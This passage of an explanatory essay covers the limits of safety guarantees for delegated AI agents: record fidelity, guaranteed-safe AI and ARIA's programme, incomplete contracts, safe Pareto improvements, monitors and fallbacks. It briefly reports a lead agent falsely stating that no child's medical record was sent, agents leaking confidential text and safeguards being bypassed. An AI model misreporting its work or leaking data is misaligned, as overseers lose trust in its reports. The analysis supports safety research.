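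Patches that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original failure in all 38 cases, and in 23 they left no other way for it to happen. Of the 22 faults that the researchers couldn't trigger, 15 caused no harm because the model or its provider's safety system refused to produce the dangerous reply. A developer who switched to another model could lose that protection without changing any code.

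## When the environment is not the one assumed

Every guarantee so far has relied on a description of the environment, and many agents now work in places that nobody has fully described. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls an environment *open* if an agent has to interpret what it observes and what its tools can do without a complete model of their effects. There, a sub-agent can keep a proved contract and the parent can still get a bad result, for four reasons:

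- An assumption turns out to be false. A travel agent keeps its payments within their limits, but the payment company lets a hotel charge more.
- An action has effects that the model leaves out. An agent summarises a confidential letter, and in doing so sends the text to the company that runs its language model.
- The contract omits something the parent values. It requires a flight and a hotel, but doesn't require their dates to match.
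- Other agents respond to the contract itself. Drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

### Linking the records to the world

The Airlock, Ciliberto and colleagues' program for checking an agent's actions, works from its own records. It can verify that recorded spending is at most 2,000 euros, but it cannot rule out an unrecorded hotel fee. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore set out two further conditions that must hold before compliance in the records implies safety in the world.

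Let w be the actual state of the world and s the state of the records, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the records validly describe the world. A valid description can be cautious. For example, "the family has spent at most 900 euros" is valid if the family has spent 850. Let C(s) mean that the records satisfy the contract's constraints, and let Safe(w) mean that the world has the protection the parties want.

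*Fidelity* requires the records to stay valid. The contract may start only when ρ(w, s) holds, and every later step must preserve it at every moment, including while prices change or a hotel cancels a room. *Adequacy* requires that

ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w).

The commitment theorem guarantees that C(s) holds throughout the contract, and fidelity guarantees that ρ(w, s) does too. Adequacy then implies Safe(w) at every moment.

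Ciliberto and colleagues work this out for payments. Before the Airlock asks the payment company to authorise a payment, it records the maximum amount in a ledger. For payment j, let aⱼ be the amount charged so far, uⱼ the limit the company has set, and rⱼ the amount in the ledger. The ledger is valid if, for every payment,

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

Adding these up shows that total charges never exceed the ledger total, which the contract keeps within the budget. The order of the steps matters because if the Airlock waited for a receipt before recording a payment, the hotel could charge the account before the payment appeared in the ledger.

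The parties can prove that uⱼ ≤ rⱼ by verifying the Airlock's program, but aⱼ ≤ uⱼ depends on the payment company. Suppose the agent authorises payments of 900, 500 and 500 euros, a total of 1,900, and the company lets merchants exceed each limit by 10%. The charges could reach 2,090 euros even though every proof was correct. If the parties know about the tolerance, the Airlock can record 990, 550 and 550 instead, and it will reject the third payment.

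Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If the hotel cancels a room on Tuesday, "the booking service confirmed this room on Monday" is still true, but "the hotel is holding this room" is not. Authenticating the confirmation shows who sent it, not whether the hotel will honour it. A contract that pays the travel agency for confirmations could therefore pay for a trip with no rooms, unless the hotel holds every confirmed room until a stated time.

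Missing effects are harder to handle because the model has no variable for them. In the case of the confidential letter, the Airlock could check every tool call and still not prevent the leak, because the agent sends the text out in requests to its language model. Once somebody notices this, the parties can run the language model on a machine they control. Other effects are almost impossible to list. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A proof that this never happens would need a model of every server the program might contact, including its bugs.

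Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties decide how to support each condition. They may prove it, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. This would at least show the family that its budget depends on a promise by the payment company. But making the company liable doesn't make the promise true, and the parties can't address a condition that nobody has thought of.

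### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that powerful AI systems come with guarantees about their effects on the world. Each guarantee has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may supply a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

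The world model should cover all possible future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should include too many outcomes rather than too few. It must also handle uncertainty that people can't express as a probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A self-driving car's million safe miles are good evidence of its safety only in similar conditions, and other drivers may change how they behave. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

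Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers' models of bridges produce estimates, not guarantees, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they did not prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

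Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Nobody could measure a body in enough detail to start the larger simulation. If a DNA synthesiser came with a safety proof, its buyer would still have to verify that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

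Some of this criticism goes too far. Dickson says that most supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a limit on the probability of harm. One reader objected that the proposal was for narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the papers Dickson criticises, made a similar point in reply, that engineers don't have to verify every possible system because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He wanted to protect infrastructure from AI attacks with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, which it now does. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs,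 and thought that building the models and writing the specifications were the harder problems.

The narrower guarantees are much more plausible, but they depend more on what the specification covers. A synthesiser that can't make any pathogen on a list may still make a dangerous one that isn't on it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its priorities but describes formal world models as hard to build. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

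Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The new director, Ammann, recalls in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers a timely international consensus less likely.

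The programme has also changed what it funds. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were likely to acquire the same abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that plan into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second funding round for systems that control physical processes and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects instead.

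ARIA says it made these changes because AI was advancing quickly and cybersecurity was urgent, not because the physical world had proved too hard to model. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But engineers can come closest to a complete model when they are modelling software, and verified software components have already withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, in an American military research programme. The new projects will therefore mainly test whether AI can make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. They will provide less evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital or a power grid well enough for a strong guarantee.

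### What the contract leaves out

A perfect world model doesn't help if the specification is wrong. If a family's contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, an agent could satisfy every clause by booking a trip that nobody can take. Proving adequacy wouldn't reveal the mistake if the parties had also left the dates out of their definition of Safe.

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. This happens because people can't foresee some situations, don't find others worth describing, and sometimes couldn't prove to a court what had happened. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI designers face the same difficulty. A designer has to translate a goal into a reward function and a learning algorithm, just as a lawyer has to translate one into clauses,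 and either may fail to capture part of the goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned.

Strong incentives can make an incomplete contract worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved this in 1991 for a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Suppose a caterer has to cook dishes, which are easy to count, and check that the ingredients are fresh, which nobody can observe. An hour of either task is equally tiring, and the caterer is willing to work eight hours for a flat fee. Since neither task pays more, the caterer may as well divide the time as the organiser asks.

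Now suppose the organiser adds a small bonus for each dish. An hour of cooking then pays more than an hour of checking, so the caterer only cooks. The bonus may persuade the caterer to work ten hours instead of eight, but if unchecked food is worthless to the organiser, the flat fee was better. In this model, the best contract has no bonus. That contract relies on a worker who will do a reasonable job without one, and a program that acts only to raise its score has no inclination to do so.

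*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent whose objective omits some of the attributes of the world that its user values, in a setting where resources are limited. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising *any* such incomplete objective indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low utility for the user.

For example, suppose the caterer has ten hours and spends x of them cooking and y checking, so x + y = 10. The caterer aims to maximise x. The table gives the organiser's utility under two assumptions about what the organiser wants.

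| Hours cooking | Hours checking | Utility if ln x + ln y | Utility if √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |

The caterer keeps cutting the time for checking because that time could go into cooking. With the logarithms, checking is indispensable, and the organiser's utility falls without limit as y approaches 0. With the square roots, the organiser can manage without checking, and utility never falls below √10 (about 3.16).

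The loss is therefore unlimited only if the agent can keep taking resources from an attribute its objective omits, and the parent can't do without that attribute. Every incomplete objective is this harmful only if every attribute is indispensable. Otherwise, an objective could omit one the parent can manage without, and the loss would be limited.

The arrangement may improve results at first and do harm only later. Suppose the caterer starts with one hour of cooking, five of checking and four to spare. Using the spare hours to cook raises the organiser's logarithmic utility from 1.61 to 3.22. Any further cooking takes time from checking, so utility falls.

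Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user can do better if the objective can refer to the full state of the world, or if the user can change the objective over time. In the example, the organiser could penalise any cut in checking, or tell the caterer to stop adding dishes once the spare hours are used up. The penalty works only if the organiser can measure the caterer's time after all, and the new instruction works only if the organiser notices the problem soon enough.

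Some omissions are easy to find with help. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI agents to search for outcomes that satisfy a draft contract but the parties might not want. A family that saw a sample trip with a hotel in June and a flight in July would add the missing clause before signing. This works only if the family recognises the problem in the example, and mismatched dates are much easier to recognise than the slow loss of something it has never thought about.

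### When other agents respond to the contract

A contract can also change how others behave. Suppliers who learn that a buying agent may spend up to 40 euros have a reason to quote 40. Hotels can write their descriptions to get higher ratings from the language model that evaluates them. In both cases, the parent's model of the environment may have been accurate until the contract gave others a reason to act differently.

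The stakes are higher when both sides delegate and can bind their agents to a position. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. If each AI commits before it can see the other's commitment, the successors are bound to demands that can't both be met.

A *safe Pareto improvement* reduces the damage from such a clash by changing the agents' instructions so that every parent does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have behaved. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

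Suppose two organisers have booked the same hall for the same night, and each sends an agent to settle the dispute. Each agent may insist on the hall or give way, and may bring lawyers or not. If only one side brings lawyers, that side gains 3 and the other loses 6, regardless of who insists or gives way. The table gives the results for organisers 1 and 2 when both or neither bring lawyers.

| | Both bring lawyers | Neither does |
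|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −5, −5 | −1, −1 |
| Only agent 1 insists | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only agent 2 insists | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better with lawyers whatever the other does, so by default both bring them. The organisers can't predict whether their agents will insist, but they can still agree on new instructions without agreeing on who deserves the hall. Each agent is told to bring no lawyers and to decide whether to insist as if its organiser would still lose 5 in a clash. The agents face the same choice as before, so each should insist exactly when it would have insisted with lawyers. If they clash, each organiser loses 1 instead of 5. Otherwise, the new instructions make no difference.

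Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument assumes that the agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. The agents must also act on a cost of 5 even though the real cost is 1. Each organiser must be able to verify the other's instructions, because an agent that arrives without lawyers loses 6 if its opponent has cheated.

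Making a clash less harmful also gives each organiser a reason to send a more aggressive agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers what one side might require of the other before taking part. One requirement is that an agent's demands be the same as if its opponent had refused to take part. A stricter one is that they be the same as if the agent had *known in advance* that its opponent would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent takes part meets the first requirement, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known its opponent would refuse.

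Later work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which the Center summarises, gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. The conditions are that the agents make their commitments independently, that each can verify how the other's would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects an opponent who refuses the improvement to bargain harder against an agent who accepts it. The Center is still studying how far these conditions can be relaxed. Without them, the parties may fail to agree on which improvement to adopt, which is another bargaining problem.

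"Safe" here is relative only to what the agents would have done by default. If both would have insisted, the new instructions leave each organiser with −1, while agreeing to share the hall would have given each 1.

### Falling back, asking and checking

A parent can check an assumption during the work if it can measure what it assumed. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model of the environment and report anything inconsistent. A monitor could easily detect that prices are 12% above their quotes. It can detect an effect missing from the model only if that effect changes something it measures. It wouldn't detect the trip with mismatched dates, because nothing unexpected happened.

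The parent also needs a plan for what happens next. Ammann describes systems whose guarantee covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Switching to the backup takes time, so the system has to keep a reserve. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, an agent renting computers on a budget of 100 euros had to start a half-hour shutdown before its bill passed 95 euros. That limit assumes continuous checks. If a program checks the bill only once an hour, the limit drops to 85 euros, because the computers may cost another 10 euros before the next check.

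This fallback relies on the same hourly rate as the original plan. If the rate doubles just after a check at 85 euros, the bill can reach 85 + 20 × 1.5 = 115 euros before the computers stop. A prepaid account with 100 euros in it would be a better fallback because it would limit the bill at any hourly rate, provided the company didn't let the account go into debt. More generally, a fallback adds the most protection when it doesn't depend on the assumption that failed.

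Sometimes the sub-agent should hand the decision back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends basing the response to a failure on whether the parent can undo the task's effects. If a reversible subtask fails, the system may give it to another agent automatically. If an irreversible and critical one fails, the system should stop it immediately or ask a human. The paper also suggests waiting periods and fees so that agents don't keep passing a task back and forth.

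Asking the parent is safe only if the sub-agent can safely wait for the answer. A purchasing agent usually can, but a car in moving traffic can't, so it needs a fallback. The parent may also not know that there is anything to ask about. A *lease* helps because the sub-agent's permission expires unless somebody renews it, so a broken connection ends the permission.

In a long chain, the parent can't always see what the agents further down are doing. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one below it and send a signed report upwards, so the parent only has to judge whether its own sub-agent monitors competently. A signature shows who wrote a report, but the report may still be wrong. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the lead agent reported that nobody had sent a child's medical record to the school, although two workers had.

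Tomašev and colleagues also propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule that a parent may delegate a task only if it can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the parent divides the task into smaller ones until it can check each one with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

This rule protects the parent from a sub-agent that wrongly reports success, and it makes the parent decide in advance what success means. The parent also needs to check the contracts together, because verifying each piece separately isn't enough. At the cold supper, both workers' results would have passed inspection.

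The rule can also favour whatever is easiest to measure. An organiser who delegates only what can be verified will delegate the cooking, but may forget about freshness because no test covers it. Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests putting tasks that are hard to measure into a separate job, so that bonuses for other work don't draw effort away from them. The organiser could pay the caterer by the dish and check the ingredients personally.
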